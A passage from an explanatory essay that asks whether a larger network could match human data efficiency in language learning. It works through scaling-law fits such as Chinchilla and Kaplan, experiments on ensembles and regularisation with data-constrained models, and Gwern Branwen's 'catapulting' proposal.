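The large joint model did best when features were fixed, as the theorem on random features would suggest, but it did worse than one small network when features were learned. Joint training presumably lets the whole collection stop learning once a few features suffice. Other forms of extra width do help ordinary networks. A single ResNet five times as wide as ResNet-28-2 scored 81.5, about the same as the average of ten narrow ones.

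Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that their separately trained networks differed in accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so averaging can't only be making up for unlucky training runs. Variance in a broader sense could still matter, since two networks can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. The account doesn't settle whether the brain's 100 trillion synapses behave more like one network or like many that learn separately.

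### Room for rare patterns

Common patterns can also crowd rare ones out of a small network. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a model that learns many regression tasks at once and has room for N features. They proved that the best such model keeps the N features with the highest scores, where a feature's score is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and the contributions within each task fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The four highest-scoring features all belong to the common task and the fifth belongs to the rare one, so a model needs room for at least five features to learn anything about the rare task.

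Small networks also forget what they learn from rare examples. Each rare example shifts the network's parameters slightly towards the rare task, but updates from common tasks push them back before the next one arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and the shift persists. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples together. Wide models built on what they retained from the previous batch, while narrow ones started almost from scratch.

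The same pattern appeared in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers inserted artificial tasks into ordinary training text, at frequencies from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also solved examples they had not trained on. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often interfered with updates from the task, while in a model with a billion parameters the two kinds of update were almost independent.

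Huang and colleagues distinguish this from sample efficiency, because their small regression models would fail on rare tasks even with unlimited data. But the two effects overlap, because a model that retains something from each rare example needs fewer of them. This fits the finding of Tirumala and colleagues that larger language models forget less. Retention could matter a great deal for language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how prediction improves with width in a very simple language model with such word frequencies, and the curves closely matched results on real text. However, the analysis isolates the limits of size and doesn't show how much data a larger model would save.

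### The floor at fixed data

None of these mechanisms can supply information that the examples lack. In the regression problem above, the model with all 100 features has an error of 0.67, of which 0.60 is signal that can't be learned from 40 examples, because they fix the weights in only 40 of 100 directions. Simon and colleagues derive a general version of this limit by breaking a task into independent patterns and giving each a learnability between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the pattern that the model captures. The learnabilities add up to at most the number of examples or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so adding features doesn't raise the limit once they outnumber the examples.

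As a network grows on fixed data, its error approaches a floor above zero. The floor depends on the number of examples, the noise in them, and the learner's prior, which determines which patterns it captures first. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) separates the effects of data and size. When data is scarce and size is plentiful, more data lowers the floor, while more size only brings the error closer to it, with diminishing returns. On this theory, a brain with a million synapses per word could be so close to its floor that doubling its synapses would save almost no data. It would be further away if it took many synapses to match one parameter, or if experience other than words used most of its capacity.

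Cheng and Spiegel reach a related limit by a different argument. Their upper bound on a network's loss includes the unavoidable loss from not knowing which of its possible predictors is correct. This part can't fall when the range of possible predictors grows, because in the worst case a learner with more possibilities has at least as much to find out. In practice, a prior that puts most of its weight on the right possibilities reduces this loss, but extra parameters alone do not.

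This is a problem for the proposal in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern Branwen rates "unlikely". In the regression theory, increasing a network's size alone only brings it to the floor, so the proposal's very high learning rates would have to lead the network to much better solutions than ordinary training does.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast more data lowers the floor. They use two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the learning curves of two types of language model on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. If the rate depends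 mainly on the language, a larger network of the same type would not improve faster with each additional word, though a learner with a different prior might.

Theory doesn't yet cover the case closest to the size explanation, in which a very large network trains on a small body of text many times. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists repeated passes through limited data as an urgent open problem. It also notes that rigorous analyses of scaling don't yet include the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

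## How much data could unlimited size save, according to fitted scaling laws?

No theory yet predicts how a very large transformer would do on a small amount of text, but researchers can fit a formula to smaller models and extend it. Patel's case against the size explanation rests on a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They modelled the final loss as

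L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It never disappears, because even a perfect model of English can't predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with N parameters, compared with that ideal. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the last two terms shrink as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling N or D cuts the corresponding term by about a fifth.

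Because the terms are added together, extra parameters don't change the data term. As a network grows on a fixed amount of text, its loss falls towards E + B/D^β but no lower. The formula therefore gives a value for the floor that the regression theory predicts.

### The constants and their correction

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They left out five runs with unusually high losses. Their constants differ from the original ones, mostly in the data term:

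| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The DeepMind team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best constants. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, so they are the better basis for calculation. They are still uncertain, with a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent and about 1,300 for B.

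### What a larger network saves

With the corrected constants, a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a size term of 0.357 and a data term of 0.356, so its loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. A larger model has a smaller size term, so it can reach the same loss with a larger data term, and therefore with fewer tokens. The last column gives the training compute as a multiple of the first model's.

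| Parameters | Tokens needed | Data saving | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 6.0 billion | 3.3 | 3 |
| 100 billion | 4.0 billion | 5.0 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 3.4 billion | 5.9 | 170 |
| 100 trillion | 3.1 billion | 6.5 | 15,000 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 billion | 6.7 | Unlimited |

The first tenfold increase in size saves 14 billion tokens. All further increases combined save only 3 billion more, because the size term is already small by then and increasing size doesn't reduce the data term.

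### The limit for a compute-optimal model

The largest possible saving has a simple form if the starting model is compute-optimal. Training takes computing in proportion to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can raise N by 1 per cent only by lowering D by about 1 per cent. The first change reduces the size term by α per cent, and the second increases the data term by β per cent. At the best split, these two effects cancel:

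α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the model's loss above E is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large network trained on D′ tokens has no size term, so its loss above E is just B/D′^β. Setting the two equal gives

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This limit is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the result as "a factor of ~10", which slightly overstates how much data size can save. The limit doesn't depend on the constants E, A and B or on the size of the starting model. Moving either corrected exponent by one standard error leaves it between 6.6 and 7.8.

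Patel adds that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true of constants near these but not of all constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to a different collection of web text with α equal to β, which makes the limit 2^(1/β). That is about 7 if β is 0.35, 16 if β is 0.25 and 1,024 if β is 0.1. A 100,000-fold saving would need a β of about 0.06, at which doubling the text would reduce the data term by only 4 per cent. In a formula of this kind, size can therefore replace an enormous amount of data only where adding data helps very little.

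A brain is also finite. If it is 20 times the size of a compute-optimal model, it saves a factor of 4.1 in data with the corrected constants and 4.5 with the original ones. That is a factor of about 1.4 per doubling of size, far below the 14, or even the 5, that the strong size explanation requires.

### Models trained past the optimum

Patel states that his calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, but he doesn't mention how much the answer changes for other models. In general, the saving from unlimited size is

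(1 + size term / data term)^(1/β),

with both terms taken from the starting model. A model that has already processed a huge amount of text for its size has a tiny data term, so the saving has no upper limit.

Such models are common. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers train small models far past the optimum because small models are cheap to run. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) gives Llama 3 as an example. The table below applies the formula to the smallest Llama 3 model and three others. The GPT-3 and Chinchilla figures come from Hoffmann and colleagues, who count the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on rather than the 500 billion that Frank uses. The frontier model has Patel's 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, a token count within his range.

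| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Saving from unlimited size, corrected constants | Same, original constants | Tokens needed with 100 trillion parameters, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.8 | 2.4 | 120 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 7.4 | 5.2 | 211 billion |
| Frontier model | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 8.3 | 3.9 | 21 trillion |
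| Smallest Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 166 | 78 | 99 billion |

The saving for the small Llama model is about 20 times the one Patel calculates, though estimates from the two sets of constants differ by a factor of two. The model's limited size accounts for 85 per cent of its loss above E, so most of its 15 trillion training tokens reduced the loss very little. A larger network could easily match its loss without them. Kaplan and colleagues found the same effect in their learning curves.

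This larger saving supports the size explanation less than it seems to, because a model trained on so much text also starts with a larger gap from people. Fifteen trillion tokens is 75,000 times the 200 million that Patel assumes a person encounters by adulthood. A network with 100 trillion parameters would reduce that ratio to about 500. For GPT-3, the ratio starts at only 1,500 but would fall only to about 600. For the frontier model, it would fall from 500,000 to about 107,000. Comparing the small Llama model's 166-fold saving with GPT-3's thousandfold gap would therefore mix figures from different models.

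### A brain-sized network and a childhood of text

With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 3.74 for a network with 100 trillion parameters trained once on 200 million tokens. The size term contributes 0.0065 of that loss and the data term 1.917. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 1.4 billion training tokens and 54 million parameters, which is about the size of the smallest models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

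Nearly all of the large network's loss above E comes from the data term. A network with a hundredth as many parameters would do almost as well on the same text, with a loss of 3.77. Under this formula, it hardly matters whether a synapse counts as one parameter or a hundredth of one, because both networks are so large that adding parameters would barely lower the loss with only 200 million tokens of training text.

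To match the frontier model in the table from 200 million tokens, the brain-sized network would need a β of about 0.59 instead of 0.37, if nothing else in the formula changed. The size explanation could still work if β rose steeply as networks grew. Tan and colleagues found something similar in models trained on mathematics problems. The slope of improvement was steeper for larger models, but it levelled off.

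### Formulas that combine size and data differently

The Chinchilla formula gives size and data separate terms, and other formulas let them interact. The earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues puts both inside a bracket:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D,

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. It has no separate constant for the unpredictability of text. When N is unlimited, the loss is (D_c/D)^α_D, which *the scaling inconsistency*, an online analysis of these laws, describes as the best possible result from D data points with arbitrarily large models.

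Unlimited size then reduces the data needed by a factor of

1 + (D / D_c) × (N_c / N)^0.74.

Kaplan's formula gives a data saving of 4.9 times for the model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, somewhat less than the Chinchilla formula gives. If the starting model instead has the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed N × D under Kaplan's formula, the saving is 1 + α_D/α_N, or only 2.4 times. For example, a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 200 million tokens would match one with about 26 million parameters trained on 470 million tokens.

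The same formula predicts much larger data savings from size when the starting model has a lot of data. The savings are a factor of about 630 for the small Llama model and 37 for the frontier model. Even so, a network with 100 trillion parameters would need about 3 trillion tokens to match the frontier model, which is 15,000 times a person's 200 million. These figures are long extrapolations, because both models have more parameters and far more training text than any model in the study.

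A newer formula covers both approaches. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, propose

L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E.

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the benefit of size depend on the amount of data. The researchers fitted it to two grids of training runs, another team's Farseer and their own SK-Grid. Farseer has 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. SK-Grid has 134 runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, on as few as 316 million tokens, not far above a person's lifetime total.

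On both grids, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the grids but wrong by several per cent where size and data were most out of balance. Videau and colleagues also measured the interaction between size and data directly from the losses, without assuming any formula. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so extra size helps less when data is scarce, as it is for a child.

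The exponent k makes no difference to the largest possible saving, because two models with the same loss must also have the same total inside the bracket. The expression (1 + β/α)^(1/β) still applies, with the new exponents:

| Training runs | Limit, Chinchilla formula | Limit, formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 14 | 7.7 |
| SK-Grid | 8.1 | 2.7 |

These limits are approximate, since the published exponents have only two digits. But the formula with k predicts held-out runs better, and it implies a smaller saving from size on both grids. On the most distant SK-Grid runs, its average error was 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the other formula. On the most distant Farseer runs, it was only slightly more accurate. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, and the two formulas were about equally accurate. The strength of the interaction therefore seems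 to vary with the data or the training method.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which too many parameters increase the loss. It adds a term for overfitting, c × N^γ / D^δ, which increases with the number of parameters, N, and decreases with the amount of distinct text, D. If N grows without limit on a fixed dataset, the predicted loss rises to that of a model that has learned nothing. Each dataset would then have a best network size, and 100 trillion parameters could be far above it.

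This conflicts with Simon and colleagues' theorem that larger models are always better, but their theorem lets each model size have its own best regularisation. The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* applies to one training recipe at a time, including its regularisation. Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with a standard recipe on only 200 million tokens eventually overfitted as they were made larger or trained on more repetitions of the text. Larger models may therefore do worse largely because the recipe is left unchanged.

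### How far the extrapolation can go

A network with 100 trillion parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest model used in the Chinchilla fit, and the 200 million tokens would be one twenty-fifth of the smallest dataset. The network would have 500,000 parameters for every token, whereas nearly all the models in the fit were trained on more tokens than they had parameters.

The Chinchilla formula described only five runs badly, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues left these out of their fit. Some models in that range had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models trained with a similar amount of computing. If such high losses are typical of large networks trained on little text, the formula exaggerates what size can do. But Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain the losses, and unsuitable training settings might have caused them.

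The formula is also less reliable for prediction than its close fit suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it fits the full set of Chinchilla runs well. But when it was fitted only to runs that used less compute and then used to predict those that used more, its errors grew with the gap in compute. The advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter has a firmer basis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant whenever α and β are about equal. But that advice concerns models with a sensible balance of size and data, so its success is little evidence that the formula would hold for a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters per token.

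Loss is an awkward measure for comparing networks with people. Gwern Branwen thinks that even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, probably predicts the next token better than a person does. If so, people can reason and hold a conversation without a low loss. The 54-million-parameter equivalent describes only how well the brain-sized network would predict text. That network could conceivably be more capable in other ways than a small model with the same loss, although nothing in the formula suggests this.

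A more serious limitation is that the Chinchilla formula covers a single pass through the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that it treats every training token as new. Its data term therefore reflects both the limited information in the text and the limited number of updates the network has made. At the batch size Kaplan and colleagues used, one pass through 200 million tokens is only about 380 updates. A network that went through the same text many times might reach a much lower loss, so E + B/D^β may not be the lowest loss that 200 million tokens could support.

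Kaplan's formula partly avoids this problem. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to models that could repeat their text until the loss on new text stopped falling, so the low limit of 2.4 is not a result of stopping after one pass. But they used the same modest regularisation throughout, and their formula failed on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. They suggested that training might behave differently with so little data. Frank estimates that a young child hears about that much language, so the formula is least reliable at the dataset size most relevant to a comparison with children.

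In a discussion of *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen rejects Patel's calculation, arguing that the Chinchilla law is designed to save computing, not data, and that it comes from old transformers with mostly rule-of-thumb settings and ordinary text. He thinks it gives only "a loose lower bound" on how sample-efficient networks could be. He points out that researchers have already cut the data needed by about a factor of ten with other recipes.

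Gwern Branwen is right that a curve fitted to one training recipe can't limit what every recipe could do. But Patel is arguing about scaling current models, and there his argument holds up well. For a model that starts out compute-optimal, the fits say unlimited size would cut the data needed by at most a factor of about 2 to 14, depending on the fit. Some formulas allow larger savings, but only for models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal for their size. The version of the size explanation that survives is Branwen's own, in which the brain's size helps only under different training conditions. For size to explain the brain's advantage, those conditions would have to help very large networks much more than small ones.

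## What happens when very large networks are trained on small fixed datasets?

Kim and colleagues ran the closest test so far of whether different training conditions favour very large networks. They asked how low the loss can go when text is scarce and computing is unlimited. They trained language models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, the amount Patel assumes a person encounters by adulthood, and repeated the text as many times as helped. The largest model is tiny compared with the brain, but it has seven parameters per training token, 140 times the ratio that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

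### Ordinary training stops improving

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, and that later passes are worth less and less. Kim and colleagues later found that, with the usual training settings, a model with 300 million parameters improved for several passes and then got worse on new text, even as its loss on the training text kept falling. Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed such runs too, but left most of them out when they fitted their formula, which implies that extra passes never do any harm.

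Extra size didn't help much either. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each size of model, but kept the usual regularisation. A tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1. The best model had 600 million parameters and a loss of 3.75, and the largest, with 1.4 billion, did slightly worse. Its shape may partly explain this, because it was unusually wide and had only 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. The researchers had used a default design and noticed the difference only late in the project.

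### Stronger regularisation makes size useful again

Kim and colleagues' main change was to increase weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. A parameter then stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the network to store chance details. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. At those models' peak learning rate, each update shrinks the parameters by about 0.3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

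With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each size, larger models were always better. The losses closely followed

L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions of parameters. The limit for an infinitely large network is therefore 3.43.

To convert a loss into a data saving, the researchers asked how much text the standard recipe would need to reach it. They found the standard recipe's best loss at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve of the form A/D^α + E. If the new recipe reaches a loss L_new with the same text that gives the standard recipe a loss L_old, the saving is

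[(L_old − E) / (L_new − E)]^(1/α).

Across the recipes Kim and colleagues studied, α was between 0.23 and 0.24 and E was between 1.89 and 1.96. At the midpoints of these ranges, the infinite network's data saving is a factor of (1.825 / 1.505)^4.26, or about 2.3, close to the 2.29 they report. The table shows the same calculation for other network sizes, using losses from the fitted formula.

| Parameters | Best number of passes | Best weight decay | Loss from the formula | Data saving over the standard recipe |
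|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 3.78 | 0.9 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 3.60 | 1.4 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 3.51 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 3.47 | 2.1 |
| 100 trillion | unknown | unknown | 3.43 | 2.3 |

Size accounts for only part of the factor of 2.29. The standard recipe's best model already had 600 million parameters, and better settings at that size reduce the text needed by a factor of about 1.8. Growing the model from there to infinite size adds a further factor of about 1.3. Size matters more when the starting model is smaller, since a regularised model with 150 million parameters needs about 2.4 times as much text as an infinite one.

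Size also stops helping much sooner than in the Chinchilla formula. Doubling the network halves the loss due to limited size, rather than cutting it by about a fifth, as one would expect if a larger network helps by averaging out random variation. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is then within 0.04 of the limit, and making it 70,000 times larger, to match the brain's synapse count, would reduce the text needed by only about another 10 per cent.

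The limit is extrapolated from four model sizes using a formula with three adjustable constants. When the researchers repeated the runs with different random starting values and data orders, the limit moved by at most 0.02, which would put the saving between about 2.1 and 2.4. They advise treating such limits as rough estimates. The steady improvement also depended on careful tuning. When they gave every model the weight decay that suited the smallest, larger models were no longer consistently better. A brain-sized network would probably need settings that nobody has looked for yet.

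### Several networks do better than one large one

Kim and colleagues got a larger saving by training several networks separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaging their scores for each possible next token. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their starting values and the order of their training text, and either difference alone gave most of the benefit.

An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single network of any size. With infinitely many members of that size, the projected loss was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each member made twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay. Those settings make each network overfit more, which hurts a single network but may help the members of an ensemble learn different things. If both the size and the number of networks grew without limit, the projected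 loss was 3.17 and the data needed fell by a factor of 5.17, but this estimate is an extrapolation from another extrapolation. The best ensemble the researchers trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each and reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

The way parameters are divided therefore matters more than their number. Kim and colleagues also trained ten networks jointly, as parts of one large network, and the result was only 0.02 better than a single network. Allen-Zhu and Li had found much the same with images. If these results carry over to the brain, its size would help far more if many parts learned separately and then pooled their predictions than if all its synapses learned together.

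The savings were similar at all four amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for the three recipes also had almost the same exponent, so better regularisation and ensembles cut the text needed by a constant factor but did not make the loss fall faster as text was added. A fivefold saving is valuable to a developer who is running out of text, but it is small compared with the gap between people and neural networks, which is a thousandfold or more.

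### A small network can keep most of the gain

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried to transfer what it had learned to one small network, a method known as distillation. They had eight networks of 300 million parameters generate new text, then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The distilled network reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary network of that size. It kept about 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary network.

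As in the earlier experiments with images, the small network could represent a solution that ordinary training had not found. If the same is true of people, adults could need far fewer synapses to use language than children need to learn it.

Even finding the better solution may not require a large network. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used a single network of 300 million parameters as the teacher, which had a loss of 3.71. A new network of the same size, trained on both the original text and text generated by the teacher, reached about 3.43, the projected limit for an infinitely large network trained in the ordinary way. Without the original text, the new network did much worse than its teacher, with a loss of 4.07.

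No network in this second experiment had more than 300 million parameters. The new network used more computing instead, processing about 13 billion tokens in all, counting repeats. On this dataset, a better procedure with more computing could achieve as much as unlimited size could. This is some evidence against the view that people's sample efficiency comes from the number of their synapses, although a brain might still use its size to get the same result in one stage.

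### Slowrun and q0

The company Q Labs runs an open challenge called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train networks on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing or time, and the entry with the lowest loss on new text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total. Each network ran ten of its 30 layers several times per prediction, which adds computing but no parameters.

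The follow-up *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving to 12.9. Its method produces many networks from a few training runs. The learning rate starts high, which pushes the network away from its current solution, then falls over two passes through the text so that the network settles into a new one. The researchers save a copy and repeat the cycle. After the first few cycles, they also train each copy partly to match the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, they combine the copies, giving more weight to those whose predictions add something the others lack.

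Eight networks trained separately for 32 passes each, or 256 in total, reached a loss of 3.048. With the same total number of passes, two networks that each went through 64 short cycles produced 128 copies with a combined loss of 3.003. Five networks with 96 cycles each reached 2.987. Training copies to match their predecessors accounted for about 0.025 of the improvement. Using all 128 copies was only slightly better than using the best 16, so adding more parameters this way also has rapidly diminishing returns.

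Q Labs measures these factors against a curve of losses from nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. Each point on the curve is the lowest loss among three model sizes trained on that amount of text. The loss is 4.73 at 100 million tokens, 3.37 at 400 million, 3.05 at a billion and 2.97 at 1.4 billion. The curve reaches a loss of 2.987 at about 1.29 billion tokens, 12.9 times the 100 million allowed.

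This baseline is much easier to beat than the one Kim and colleagues used. According to Mandal and colleagues, a single 1.8-billion-parameter network reached a loss of 3.80 after one ordinary pass and 3.365 after four. On the nanochat curve, those losses correspond to data savings by factors of about 2.3 and 4.0. Compared with four ordinary passes, the full q0 method saves a factor of about 3.2. The nanochat curve is also quite flat beyond a billion tokens, so the rise in the savings factor from ten to 12.9 reflects a drop in loss of only 0.06.

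Comparing the published factors directly would therefore be misleading:

| Result | Training text | Baseline | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one network of 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million tokens | Standard recipe with tuned size and passes | 2.09 |
| Kim and colleagues, five such networks | 200 million tokens | Same | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, projected limit | 200 million tokens | Same | 5.17 |
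| Q Labs, ensemble with 18 billion parameters | 100 million tokens | Nanochat curve | 10 |
| Mandal and colleagues, five networks with 96 cycles each | 100 million tokens | Nanochat curve | 12.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, further training on mathematics | 4 billion tokens | Published settings on 73 billion tokens | 17.5 |

The last row has the largest factor and perhaps the weakest baseline. In that experiment, the researchers further trained an existing three-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. With published settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3 to 30.6 per cent. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised it to 35.8, and an ensemble of eight networks reached 40.6, slightly above the 39.2 that the published settings reached with all 73 billion tokens. The researchers also averaged the parameters of the eight networks into a single network of the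 original size, which scored slightly higher than the ensemble, so the data saving did not require a larger final network.

Slowrun's factors exceed the limit of about seven that the Chinchilla formula gives for a network of unlimited size. But they don't show what a larger single network can do, because they come from a mixture of repetition, regularisation, extra computing and ensembles.

### What models learn from a childhood's worth of text

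Lower loss brought better answers. Mandal and colleagues tested their best ensemble on three sets of multiple-choice questions without giving it any examples first. It got 49 per cent right on ARC-Easy (school science), 68 per cent on PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and 81 per cent on SciQ (also science). Guessing would give about 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The ensemble averaged 66 per cent, far above the 39 per cent for nanochat models trained on the same amount of text and about the same as nanochat models trained on 1.6 billion tokens.

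The training text contained about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. Many 12-year-olds would probably do better than the network on easy school science questions, although they have also had lessons, books and years of handling real objects. This suggests that even a network trained with a good recipe can do less than a child, but measuring the gap would require children's scores on the same questions.

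In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen lists the BabyLM Challenge, with its similar limit of 100 million words, as one of several cases where networks seem to learn from small data about as well as people or animals do. He also mentions models trained on simple children's stories, and a comparison of newborn chicks' eyesight with that of networks given similar visual experience. If he is right, the puzzle is why networks that learn well in narrow comparisons still need so much text to become generally capable. We can't learn from a contest like BabyLM whether size is the answer, because entrants can change the network's design, the training task and the text as well as the number of parameters.

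### How far the experiments are from the brain

With 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words, a person has about 500,000 synapses for every word encountered by adulthood. The experiments cover a range of ratios, but all of them fall well short:

| Learner | Parameters or synapses | Tokens or words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model following the Chinchilla rule | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.05 |
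| Largest single network, Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 7 |
| Largest ensemble, Kim and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 million | 35 |
| Single network, Mandal and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 100 million | 18 |
| Ensemble, Q Labs | 18 billion | 100 million | 180 |
| All 128 copies, Mandal and colleagues | 230 billion | 100 million | 2,300 |
| Person | 100 trillion | 200 million | 500,000 |

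The 128 copies come closest to the brain's ratio, but they are not comparable to one network of 230 billion parameters because they come from only two training runs and consecutive copies are closely related. The brain's ratio is more than 25,000 times the largest ratio for a single network in the table.

If the formula from Kim and colleagues holds at larger sizes, a single network with the brain's ratio would do hardly better than one with seven parameters per token. But the formula describes gradual improvement among four small models, so a network might still suddenly start to learn in a different way at a size nobody has tried. Gwern Branwen's proposal is based on that possibility.

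### Gwern Branwen's proposal

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests a common cause for two differences between language models and people. Language models remember more facts than any person but make simple mistakes on unfamiliar problems, while people forget most of what they read, and nearly all of their early childhood, but cope better with new situations. On Branwen's account, a language model quickly finds a nearby solution made up of memorised text and statistical shortcuts. Because that solution lowers the loss, training keeps refining it and never reaches one that captures how the data really work.

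His main evidence that better solutions exist is grokking. In the original experiment, a small network trained on a simple arithmetic task soon memorised all its training examples but failed on nearly all new ones. After much more training, it sometimes began to solve the new ones too, because by then it had replaced memorisation with a general method. Weight decay makes this change more likely, presumably because memorising many separate answers takes larger parameters than one method that produces them all.

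Grokking takes so long even on toy problems that training a full-sized language model until it happens would be far too expensive. Branwen proposes forcing grokking with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high and falls again. The high phases would throw the network out of its current solution, which he calls catapulting, and the low phases would let it settle into a better one. He argues that this works only if the network is enormous, for two reasons. A network with far more parameters than it needs has smooth paths between different solutions, so it can move far without getting stuck. It can also average over a very large family of solutions, so none of its predictions depends on a few precisely set parameters.

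The network he proposes would be deep and narrow, since he believes that wide networks tend to memorise more. It could train on its 100 million words of text several times. With 10 to 100 trillion parameters, it would have between 100,000 and a million parameters per word, a range that includes the brain's ratio.

Branwen's argument for this size doesn't rely on the brain. Networks that grok are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their task seems to require, and he assumes that a GPT-4-level model has roughly one trillion parameters. He also cites a theory of why tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. By its rough estimates, networks trained on ImageNet are at least 100 times too small to resist such changes, and he loosely extends this to language models.

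The proposal would also explain why children learn in spurts and go through long periods of strange mistakes, much as a network's loss jumps each time its learning rate rises. Branwen compares language models to savants, people who can recall whole books or calculate dates but often struggle with abstract ideas. These parallels are suggestive at best, and his essay includes evidence against a simple trade-off between memory and understanding. In research on spaced repetition, which means reviewing material at increasing intervals, people who remember more also seem to understand and generalise better.

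### Testing the proposal

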